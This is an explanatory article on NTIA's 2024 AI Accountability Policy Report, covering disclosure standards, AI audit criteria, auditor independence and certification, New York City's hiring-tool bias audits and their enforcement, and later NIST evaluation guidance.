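# The NTIA AI Accountability Policy Report: its recommendations on guidance, audits and liability

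## The report and its chain from disclosure to consequences

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Accountability Policy Report on March 27, 2024. The report recommends ways to make the organizations that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer for what those systems do. NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It has no power to regulate AI, so its recommendations to other federal agencies, Congress and companies are not binding.

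For NTIA, an accountable organization must be able to assure others that its AI system deserves their trust, and must face consequences when the system does not. NTIA cited a definition by Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who describe accountability as a relation between an agent, which has to justify its conduct, and a forum, which supervises, questions and judges the agent. Under this definition, a company that explains itself to an audience that cannot judge it is not accountable.

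### How NTIA came to write it

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* opened the inquiry on April 13, 2023, with comments due by June 12. NTIA asked which audits, assessments and other measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. It also asked how supposed accountability measures might hide risks. It took the meaning of "trustworthy" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's list of attributes includes validity, safety, security, privacy, explainability and the management of harmful bias.

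According to the report's introduction (NTIA, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, 2024), the request for comment contained 34 questions and drew more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organizations or people writing on their behalf. Of the organizational comments, roughly 48% came from industry, 37% from nonprofit advocacy groups, and 15% from universities and other research bodies.

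Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, was the principal author. Individuals and organizations raised rather different concerns in their comments. According to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), about 47% of the individual commenters objected that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. The report barely covers this subject because the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office were already studying it. NTIA also limited its scope mostly to developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which put them to use. It calls both "AI actors". Users, vendors and others can cause harm too, but NTIA judged developers and deployers the most relevant targets for policy.

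The executive summary, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), sorts eight recommendations into three groups:

- Guidance: (1) guidelines for AI audits and auditors; (2) better standard disclosures about AI systems; (3) advice on how existing liability rules apply to AI, and on supplementing them where needed.
- Support: (4) investment in the people, datasets, computing power and access tools that evaluators need; (5) research on testing, on access to AI systems and on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.
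- Regulatory requirements: (6) mandatory independent evaluations and inspections for high-risk systems, as needed; (7) federal capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across sectors, for example through registries of incidents and audits; (8) sound AI governance as a condition of federal contracts and grants.

The three guidance recommendations are the least demanding. Under each, federal agencies would work with "stakeholders" (companies, researchers, advocacy groups, affected communities) to produce guidelines, formats or advice, and nobody outside government would have to do anything. Only the third group of recommendations would impose requirements.

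### The chain, link by link

NTIA reasons in a chain from disclosure to consequences. Information about an AI system supports independent evaluation, meaning a test or review by someone other than the system's developer or deployer. Evaluation then informs the three kinds of consequences NTIA names, which are legal liability, regulation and market consequences. NTIA calls the information and the evaluations "accountability inputs" because they help others hold a company to account but impose no penalty themselves.

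NTIA gives the example of a policy that leads developers of high-risk systems to disclose details of their training data, along with the model's characteristics and the limits of its performance. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," NTIA wrote, since the effect depends on liability law, on regulation and on whether customers can use what they learn. Suppose the developer of a hiring tool publishes a description of the people whose records were used to train it. An employer could compare those people with its own applicants, and an evaluator could test whether the tool treats groups differently. A rejected applicant could then use the result in a discrimination claim, a regulator could open a case, or the employer could buy another product. If none of them acts, the developer faces no consequences for the weakness it disclosed.

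Several commenters made the same objection more sharply. Generally Intelligent, an AI company, warned that disclosure requirements without consequences can be a "decoy". The Cordell Institute, a research center on law and medicine, wrote of "AI half-measures" that look like governance but impose no consequences on those who cause harm.

Information enters the chain in three forms. Documentation is the record a company keeps of its design choices, training data, controls and test results. Disclosures are the information it gives to others. Access lets outsiders get information from the system themselves, for example by running their own inputs through it. Goodman recommended a mix of disclosures ("push") and access ("pull"), with some of it mandatory and some voluntary.

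The need arises because knowledge is spread unevenly along the value chain, the series of organizations that supply, build, adapt and use a system. The employer in the example may not know whom the training data represents. The developer of an image generator may not know how others have adapted its model or what deepfakes they have made with it. People affected by a system may not know that AI was involved.

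This link breaks most simply when no record exists. The law firm DLA Piper suggested that companies keep documentation for three years after a system goes out of use, while a group of music-industry associations wanted at least seven. Goodman agreed that records should be kept for some years after a system goes out of use but did not specify how many.

The chain can also break when evaluators lack enough access to a model, and how much they need depends on the question. A researcher may need only a lending model's inputs and outputs to find out whether it discriminates, but an evaluator needs far more to find out what a criminal could do with a stolen model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous capabilities, told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate the position of someone who holds the model's architecture and parameters. Access on that scale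 may expose researchers to lawsuits for breaching copyright or terms of service, reveal companies' trade secrets, and leak personal data. Goodman proposed vetting researchers, limiting and monitoring what they see, and routing access through controlled software interfaces.

A disclosure is the company's own account of its product. An evaluator can check that account or measure the system against criteria the company did not choose. Evaluation includes audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures. This link in the chain fails if evaluators lack agreed methods or depend too heavily on the companies that pay them. NTIA considered the methods immature in 2024. It wrote that evaluators who cannot yet rely on consensus standards should show their work, so that others can evaluate the evaluators.

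Liability, one of the three outlets, is legal responsibility for harm, which injured people usually enforce by suing for damages. Better information helps them with the first step, learning that an AI system was involved and showing that it caused the harm. It does not settle who along the value chain should pay, which NTIA left mostly to courts and legislatures.

Regulators have the same problem with opaque systems, and some already have strong remedies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has obtained orders requiring companies to destroy algorithms they developed from unlawfully obtained data. Goodman cites Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who observed that many other agencies cannot require companies to retain data, code and models, cannot subpoena such material, and lack the skill to audit it. Without these powers and skills,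 an agency cannot follow up on an evaluation it receives.

NTIA's model for the market was ENERGY STAR, the voluntary federal labeling program for energy-efficient products, in which about 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers take part. A label for trustworthy AI might likewise reward good products. But while the buyer of an efficient refrigerator gets the lower electricity bill, a biased hiring tool harms applicants who had no say in the purchase, and its buyer may never feel that harm. Market pressure should therefore work best where the customer and the affected person are the same, which they often aren't in NTIA's high-risk cases, such as hiring and lending.

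In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. Researchers can test a public chatbot without any help from its developer, so evaluation does not always require disclosure. A false claim in an advertisement can lead directly to an FTC case, as it did in 2015 for sellers of apps that supposedly detected melanoma. Later steps can also influence earlier ones. Goodman wrote that the needs of people bringing legal claims should shape what companies document.

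NTIA's advice that policymakers "should not hesitate to consider" the eight recommendations "independently" raises a harder problem. The advice is politically sensible, since a government rarely adopts eight proposals at once, but it fits poorly with the chain from disclosure to consequences. If inputs such as disclosure matter mainly because of the consequences they lead to, a government that adopts only the disclosure recommendation gets much less than an eighth of the benefit, unless courts or regulators can already use what companies disclose.

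### The disclosure and access recommendation

In its second recommendation, NTIA asks agencies to improve "standard information disclosures", listing a system's models, architecture, training data, inputs and outputs, performance, limitations, appropriate use and testing. The recommendation is headed "Disclosure and access", but the practical measures on access, such as tools and protected channels for researchers, are in the fourth recommendation.

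Developers already had several kinds of document to choose from, which NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) describes:

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | A training dataset: why and how its makers collected it, what it contains, recommended uses |
| Model card | One model: intended and foreseeable unintended uses, measured performance (including for different groups of people), training and evaluation data, ethical caveats |
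| System card | A whole system, often several models working together, and how it performs a task in its setting |
| Technical report | A longer account of training and capabilities, often issued with a card |
| "Nutrition label" | The most important facts in a short, fixed format that allows comparison |

Commenters disagreed about who these documents are for. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that an average person can understand. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had experts and trained community members in mind, and Mozilla thought that cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations. Researchers at Berkeley said the long cards then in use were important but were not serving users or affected people. NTIA proposed disclosure at several levels of detail, with a plain-language label for the public, fuller documents for specialists, and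 confidential reports to government on matters such as large training runs.

Confidential reporting to an agency partly answers the main objection to disclosure. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization, argued that a duty to reveal data sources could expose trade secrets and have a chilling effect. DLA Piper added that a more transparent model is easier for bad actors to manipulate. Confidentiality reduces both risks, but it also keeps the information from competitors, journalists and injured people.

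What developers had published about their models by early 2024 was very uneven, which is the best evidence for a common standard. Google, Meta and OpenAI all cited the same 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, which proposed the model card and listed what it should contain. Google's card for PaLM 2 discussed uses and limitations but gave little detail on training data. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from the web collection CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its training method or how the dataset was built. BLOOMZ, from the BigScience research project, came with a short model card, a detailed dataset card and a paper on its training.

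NTIA concluded that such differences prevent meaningful comparison, and that a reader cannot tell whether a gap reflects concealment or ignorance. Even with a shared template, Meta disclosed less about its second model than about its first, which suggests that the developers lacked a reason to fill it in.

NTIA's remedy was a standard baseline, the minimum that every disclosure would contain. It recommended supporting a NIST-led process to write guidance on such a baseline for AI systems and certain models. The practice could then spread if government suppliers, contractors and grantees committed to using the baseline. NTIA also suggested that government could make disclosures easier to find, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with EDGAR, its public database of company filings. Developers would have to update the documents as they changed their systems.

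NTIA wrote of Congress's role that "Legislation is not necessary for this activity to advance, but it could accelerate it." This is right about the activity, since NIST can convene experts and publish a format under its existing powers, but much less convincing about the result. The Food and Drug Administration mandates the Nutrition Facts panel on food, which is NTIA's favorite analogy. Data & Society, a research institute, told NTIA that without binding rules documentation practices would stay "voluntary, scattered, and wholly unsynchronized", and the record from LLaMA to GPT-4 supports that view. NTIA partly conceded the point elsewhere in the report when it wrote that some information flow should be mandatory.

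### The report since January 2025

Much of the report relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, after NTIA requested comment but before it published the report. The order assigned NIST work on AI testing and evaluation that NTIA counted toward its first recommendation. It also required developers of certain very capable models to disclose information to the federal government. NTIA called its recommendations a "natural follow-on" to the order.

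President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The report lost its sponsor, but it had no legal force, so there was nothing to repeal. NTIA still had the report's chapter on disclosures online in July 2026. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which NTIA also drew on, dates from January 2023 and did not depend on the order.

In a fact sheet on the day of publication, NTIA (2024) promised to build accountability structures with the private sector and to support the recommendations within government, but it named no deadline, budget or first step. NTIA's next large piece of AI work was a July 2024 report on models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, had told reporters that the two inquiries were related, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024).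 After the change of government, the Commerce Department shifted its focus, and in June 2025 it renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had wanted Congress to fund, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Werner (2024), in *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications*, a company blog post updated in March 2026, notes the new policy direction and still ranks the accountability report among the most comprehensive federal efforts to define AI accountability.

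NIST kept the idea of a standard baseline in a modest form. In 2025 it began a pilot project to prepare early drafts for standards bodies, and the documentation of AI models and datasets was among the first topics. Any resulting standard will be voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

California imposed binding duties through a state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers of the most capable models must publish a report with each new model that states its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties cover part of what a model card contains and do not include the breakdown of training data that Meta published once and then dropped.

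The newest idea at the federal level is still a proposal. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October 2026 on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. NTIA's 2024 list did not include this requirement.

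## What an AI audit should cover

In its first recommendation, NTIA calls for guidelines for AI audits and auditors. An audit is an independent check of an AI system, or the organization responsible for it, against stated claims or criteria. The guidelines would set out what an audit examines and how auditors conduct it. Some parts would apply to all AI systems and others to a particular risk or field, such as hiring.

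### Checking claims and applying criteria

NTIA distinguished two kinds of evaluation. In claim validation, the auditor checks whether the system performs as its maker says, within the limits the maker has stated. In a criteria-based audit, the auditor applies tests that do not depend on the maker's claims. These tests can be narrow, such as checking whether a system produces unlawfully discriminatory results, or cover its whole design and management.

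Claim validation often gives a plain yes or no, and a "no" can have legal consequences because federal and state consumer protection laws already prohibit false commercial claims. Trail of Bits, a security firm, told NTIA that audits should test verifiable claims instead of accepted benchmarks. The weakness is that the company chooses which claims to make, so it can limit the audit by promising little, or by promising accuracy without mentioning fairness. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labor organization, objected to certification on similar grounds. It said that certificates generally show only that a developer followed a promised set of guidelines, typically written by the developer or its industry.

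NTIA recommended that audits should at least be able to check claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. Audits should also apply "substantive criteria arrived at through broad stakeholder inquiry", whatever the maker claims. An earlier chapter of the report treats claim validation as the minimum and makes the scope of an audit depend on the level of risk, the sector, the maturity of the methods and the money available, but the recommendation omits these conditions. Agencies writing the guidelines would probably have to restore them, since a full criteria-based audit of every low-risk chatbot would be expensive and often lack agreed criteria.

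### A hiring tool as an example

An invented example shows why claim validation is not enough. A vendor claims that its tool for screening job applications agrees with human recruiters 90% of the time. An auditor tests it on 100 men and 100 women whom recruiters have also assessed. The tool agrees with the recruiters in 91% of cases, so the claim is true, but it selects 50 of the men and only 30 of the women.

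The selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.30 for women, so the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.60. Under the "four-fifths rule", US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts one group at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the rule with a similar calculation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". In the example, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. But the ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the men and women who applied may have differed in qualifications that the job really requires.

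The 91% agreement rate doesn't show whether the tool introduced the disparity or reproduced an existing one. The tool and the recruiters disagreed about 18 of the 200 applicants. If the recruiters would have rejected nine of the men the tool selected and accepted nine of the women it rejected, they would have chosen 41 men and 39 women, a ratio of 0.95, and the tool would have introduced the disparity. But if the disagreements cancelled out within each sex, the recruiters would also have chosen 50 men and 30 women, and the tool would have reproduced a disparity in their own choices.

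NTIA's recommendation names claims and four further areas of review, which makes five elements in all:

| Element | What the auditor checks | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim substantiation | Whether the system does what its maker says | Measured agreement of 91% supports the claim of 90% |
| Acceptable risk | Whether the maker has found, reduced and managed possible harms | Whether the vendor looked for a gap between men and women, and can justify a ratio of 0.60 |
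| Data quality | Where the data came from, how well it represents people, and who manages it | Whether the vendor trained the tool on past hiring decisions that favored men |
| Process controls | Who is responsible for the system, and how they monitor and correct it | Whether anyone rechecks selection rates after an update |
| Communication | Whether documents and disclosures tell others what they need to know | Whether employers learn of the 0.60 as well as the 91% |

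Process controls appeal to auditors, who can examine them even where outcomes are hard to measure. NTIA saw a precedent in audits of environmental and social performance, where a company may attest to its best efforts, such as auditing its own suppliers, when nobody can measure the result. The precedent fits hiring less well, because an auditor can count whom a tool selects. A vendor with an exemplary schedule of bias reviews could still sell a tool with a ratio of 0.60.

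Commenters strongly supported evaluating AI systems throughout their life cycle. Resolution Economics, a consulting firm, wanted a new audit whenever an algorithm receives a major update. NTIA thought each organization in the value chain should be accountable for its own part, much as a payroll processor gives its clients audited reports on its controls. The vendor in the example would have to support its claims about the tool, and the employer to answer for how it used the scores.

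### The limits of technical standards

Audit results can't be compared if every auditor invents their own criteria, and technical standards are the usual remedy. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish requirements for what an organization "shall" do and guidelines for what it "should" do. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that the word "audit" means little without a generally accepted body of standards behind it. Readers otherwise cannot tell how much work the auditor did or how certain the findings are.

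NTIA considered international standards vital but had reservations about them. The standards were immature in 2024, when the field had not yet agreed on basic terminology. ISO usually takes about three years to get from a first proposal to publication, so a standard may describe a technology that has already changed.

NTIA also worried that industry dominated the development of standards. Buying the standards that commenters cited would have cost over $1,700, and outsiders could read at least one draft, on AI impact assessment, only through ISO or a national member body. A large developer can easily afford the standards, but a group representing job applicants may not be able to. NTIA wanted government to help such groups take part and get access to the documents.

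The last and most serious caveat is that technical standards are often not normative, meaning they avoid deciding what is right or acceptable. A standard can specify how to calculate a selection ratio and how many applicants to include without specifying whether 0.60 is too low. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a standard for bias audits might have to define how much variation between races or sexes is permissible. Engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide that. NTIA saw some benefit in leaving thresholds out, since a measurement method can stay useful as views about acceptable risk change. But it concluded that compliance with such a standard does not show that a risk is acceptable, and that law or regulation must set the limit.

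NTIA suggested a modular set of standards, with a parent standard for what all systems have in common and further standards for particular sectors or types of model. This would make audits more comparable, but the standards would include the missing limits only if someone with the authority to set those limits wrote them in.

Until there are agreed standards, NTIA said, auditors should disclose their methods and the criteria for their independence. In the invented example, this would at least reveal if an auditor had measured agreement with recruiters but never compared men with women. To check the figures, however, a reader would also need the data, and NTIA acknowledged that trade secrets may make evaluations difficult to repeat.

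### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried something close to this. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on July 5, 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

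The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, or that it scores above the median, and divides this by the share for the group with the highest share. Local Law 144 prescribes this calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the invented tool's ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also do not settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

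*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check on employers, made a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

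These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and some may have sent notices by email. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, because a tool falls outside it if human judgment carries enough weight in the decision. Two companies can use the same software slightly differently, and only one of them will need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

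Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that employers published were low enough to cause concern (below 0.8), but these ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Employers had a reason to hide bad results, which could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a case. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

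Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because an audit with many ratios needs only one below 0.8 to be counted. Missing information was a bigger problem, since in 83% of the audits the auditor left applicants of unknown race or sex out of the calculation.

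The researchers worked out how much this could matter. They assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, and calculated that group's selection rate if the tool had rejected all of them or selected all of them:

selected ÷ (known + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (known + missing)

Suppose another 50 applicants in the invented example had not stated their sex. The women's selection rate could be as low as 30/150, or 0.20, or as high as 80/150, or 0.53. Compared with the men's rate of 0.50, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.07. When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that this is an extreme case. When they made the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

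They also found faults in the data that auditors did have. Local Law 144 lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may use test data when real data is scarce, and in one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Readers may learn nothing about the tool from such an audit, even if it follows the prescribed formula exactly.

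The study supports NTIA's interim answer up to a point. Outsiders could catch the random scores because auditors had published something about their methods. But the work took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city kept no central collection of audits, and they could not recover data that the auditors never had. They also could not make anyone correct a bad audit, since enforcement was DCWP's job.

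### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, examined complaint records, called the city's 311 line as test complainants and rechecked DCWP's reviews of employers. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 311 line misrouted 75% of the test calls, so they never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

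DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential instances, which nobody had fully investigated. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not cover those that had published none. Even with a prescribed formula, the two public bodies reached very different conclusions from the same documents. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it had used neither.

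DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter because a rejected applicant seldom knows a tool was involved, so a system that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

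*Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities.

Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches from New York City's. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect but does not require an audit. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits, though a court may consider an employer's tests for bias when it judges a discrimination claim. NTIA's reasoning calls for combining a substantive rule like Illinois's, which Local Law 144 lacks,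 with the compulsory measurement of bias that New York City requires.

### Guidance for evaluators in 2026

Federal guidance since the NTIA report has come mainly from NIST and has dealt more with testing methods than with complete audits. On January 30, 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in which software runs and scores a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three stages, which are choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledged that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a further publication intended to make benchmark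 results more statistically valid.

NIST also tests models itself, as it has tested facial recognition software since 2002. Defense One (2026) described NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation program, which gives models data they have not seen before. In the first tasks, models analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Withholding the test data makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, an advantage over tests whose questions are public.

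In November 2026 NIST requested comments on another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means the extra ability people gain from using an AI system, for example in carrying out a dangerous biological procedure. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" in a bulletin NIST (2026) sent the same month, and the center now uses the acronym CAISSI.

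All this helps an auditor measure what a model can do. It helps much less with data governance or process controls, and it does not define what result is good enough. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, also leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

The most detailed recent proposal for complete audits comes from outside government. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January. The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, which is the combination NTIA wanted.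 They would examine the whole organization, including AI systems it uses only internally.

The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company, so their conclusions can extend further beyond a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the most advanced companies to move soon afterwards to AAL-2, which gives auditors more access to confidential information.

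An AAL describes how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's findings, not how safe the system is. An AAL-2 audit could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. The auditors' criteria would be regulations, industry best practices and the company's own policies. Where regulations set no limit, the auditors would have to rely on standards that the industry wrote for itself.

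Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Local Law 144 sets only an annual deadline, and Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. For frontier AI, continuous checks would require access and tools that auditors mostly lack. Assurance levels AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible in January 2026, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

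## Who may audit, and who checks the auditors

NTIA's first recommendation covers auditors as well as audits. Goodman expected the guidelines to lead to certifications for auditors and a way for regulators to recognize suitable ones. Few people could have met a demanding standard in 2024. The research organization GovAI told NTIA that only a few individuals and organizations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models.

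### Why companies should not audit only themselves

NTIA thought self-assessment was useful. A company's own staff can see data, code and test results that outsiders may never get, and Goodman considered internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. Internal evaluations also produce the records that an outside auditor starts with. Sometimes a company cannot safely give outsiders access to a model. The Alignment Research Center wanted such companies to state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test, and what they would do if they found one.

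The effect of an internal evaluation depends on who in the company hears about it and how much management cares. Employees may also judge their employer's product more gently than an outsider would. IEEE, the engineering society, told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest".

BSA, a software trade association, warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their self-assessments. BSA had an interest in saying this, because its members would have to do the publishing, but the argument is plausible. A frank list of faults helps engineers, but it could also help someone suing the company. The argument also supports outside audits, which let a company keep its internal review private while someone else reports to the public.

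### Certification and the supply of auditors

Auditor certification is formal recognition that a person or firm is qualified to audit, and is separate from certification of an AI system. In its recommendation, NTIA gives three reasons for certifying auditors: they need expertise, they need independence, and they see sensitive information. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, wanted AI auditors to be licensed, be held to ethical standards, and have their work peer reviewed and inspected. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, added that certified auditors should be liable for false assurance.

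ForHumanity had already helped develop a certification that trains auditors to look for risks to people with disabilities. An auditor with that training may not know how to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a client would not learn much from a general certificate for AI auditors. Certification probably has to be specific to particular risks or sectors, as NTIA expected audit criteria to be.

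Goodman found little disagreement that a professional standard should define independence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. It defines independence partly by the other services the auditor sold the company in the previous 12 months.

Each new condition on who may audit excludes some of the few people able to do the work. Mozilla told the European Commission in 2023 that few organizations were ready to carry out the Digital Services Act audits, and that many of the likely auditors had ties to the industry. Anthropic told NTIA that red-teaming talent was concentrated in private AI labs. An engineer who recently left such a lab may understand its models better than any other auditor, but may also have a financial interest in the lab through shares.

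Goodman acknowledged that strict requirements reduce the supply of auditors and may raise prices, at least at first, while looser ones bring in more auditors but risk weaker audits. NTIA's long-term answer was to train more people, and it hoped the new certification programs would help. It thought that, in the meantime, openness about an audit's goals and methods might be the most important check on quality.

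The dilemma is somewhat milder for independence than for expertise. A rule about recent services, like the European one, temporarily bars a firm from auditing a particular client, whereas a demanding examination excludes anyone who fails it from every audit.

### Paying clients, weak audits and secrecy

An auditor who meets every formal test of independence may still depend on the client, because the client usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Some commenters therefore warned NTIA that companies can "capture" the auditors they pay. Restricting the other services that auditors sell to clients does not remove this pressure, because it comes from the audit fee itself. Data & Society suggested finding other ways to fund audits. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund from which a public body hires the auditors. NTIA mentioned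 Data & Society's suggestion but did not include it in the recommendation.

Capture can lead to audit-washing, the use of a weak audit to make a system look safer or fairer than it is. Without lying, the vendor in the hiring example could commission an audit of its 90% accuracy claim, pass, and advertise an "independently audited" tool without mentioning the gap between men and women. Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders, told NTIA that without mandatory standards companies have an incentive to "social wash" their AI assessments.

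One commenter, Farley, thought that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favor lax audits. Careful auditors are likely to lose business wherever customers cannot tell a strict audit from a lax one, because both end in a favorable report, but the lax one costs less and is less likely to embarrass the client. NTIA saw a similar danger in audits of companies' environmental and social performance, where auditors use so many different standards that the results may mean little. Those audits became more standardized as governments required or rewarded better reporting.

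Even a good audit does little for accountability if nobody outside the company learns the result. In New York City, auditors reported that clients had paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them. Red-teamers may have to sign nondisclosure agreements before testing a model, which limits what they can tell the public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how to get dangerous instructions out of a model would help people misuse it. An agreement could protect those details and still let testers publish what they tested and what they concluded.

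### The example of financial auditing

Financial auditors have faced these problems for much longer. The accounting firm PwC, which sells audits, told NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". The US system grew out of crises. Congress first required public companies to report their finances after the stock market crash of 1929, and it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. As Goodman describes it, the system has five main parts:

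1. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting standards that companies follow in their reports.
2. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognizes these standards as "generally accepted". The law allows this only if the private body meets certain criteria, such as keeping its standards current, and the SEC can still set standards itself.
3. A company's management prepares the accounts and certifies its claims about the figures and about the controls behind them.
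4. An independent certified accountant checks those claims against the standards.
5. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under SEC oversight, registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms, and investigates and disciplines those that break the rules.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline financial auditors because licensing alone had not been enough. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, employed licensed accountants and was one of the largest accounting firms in the world.

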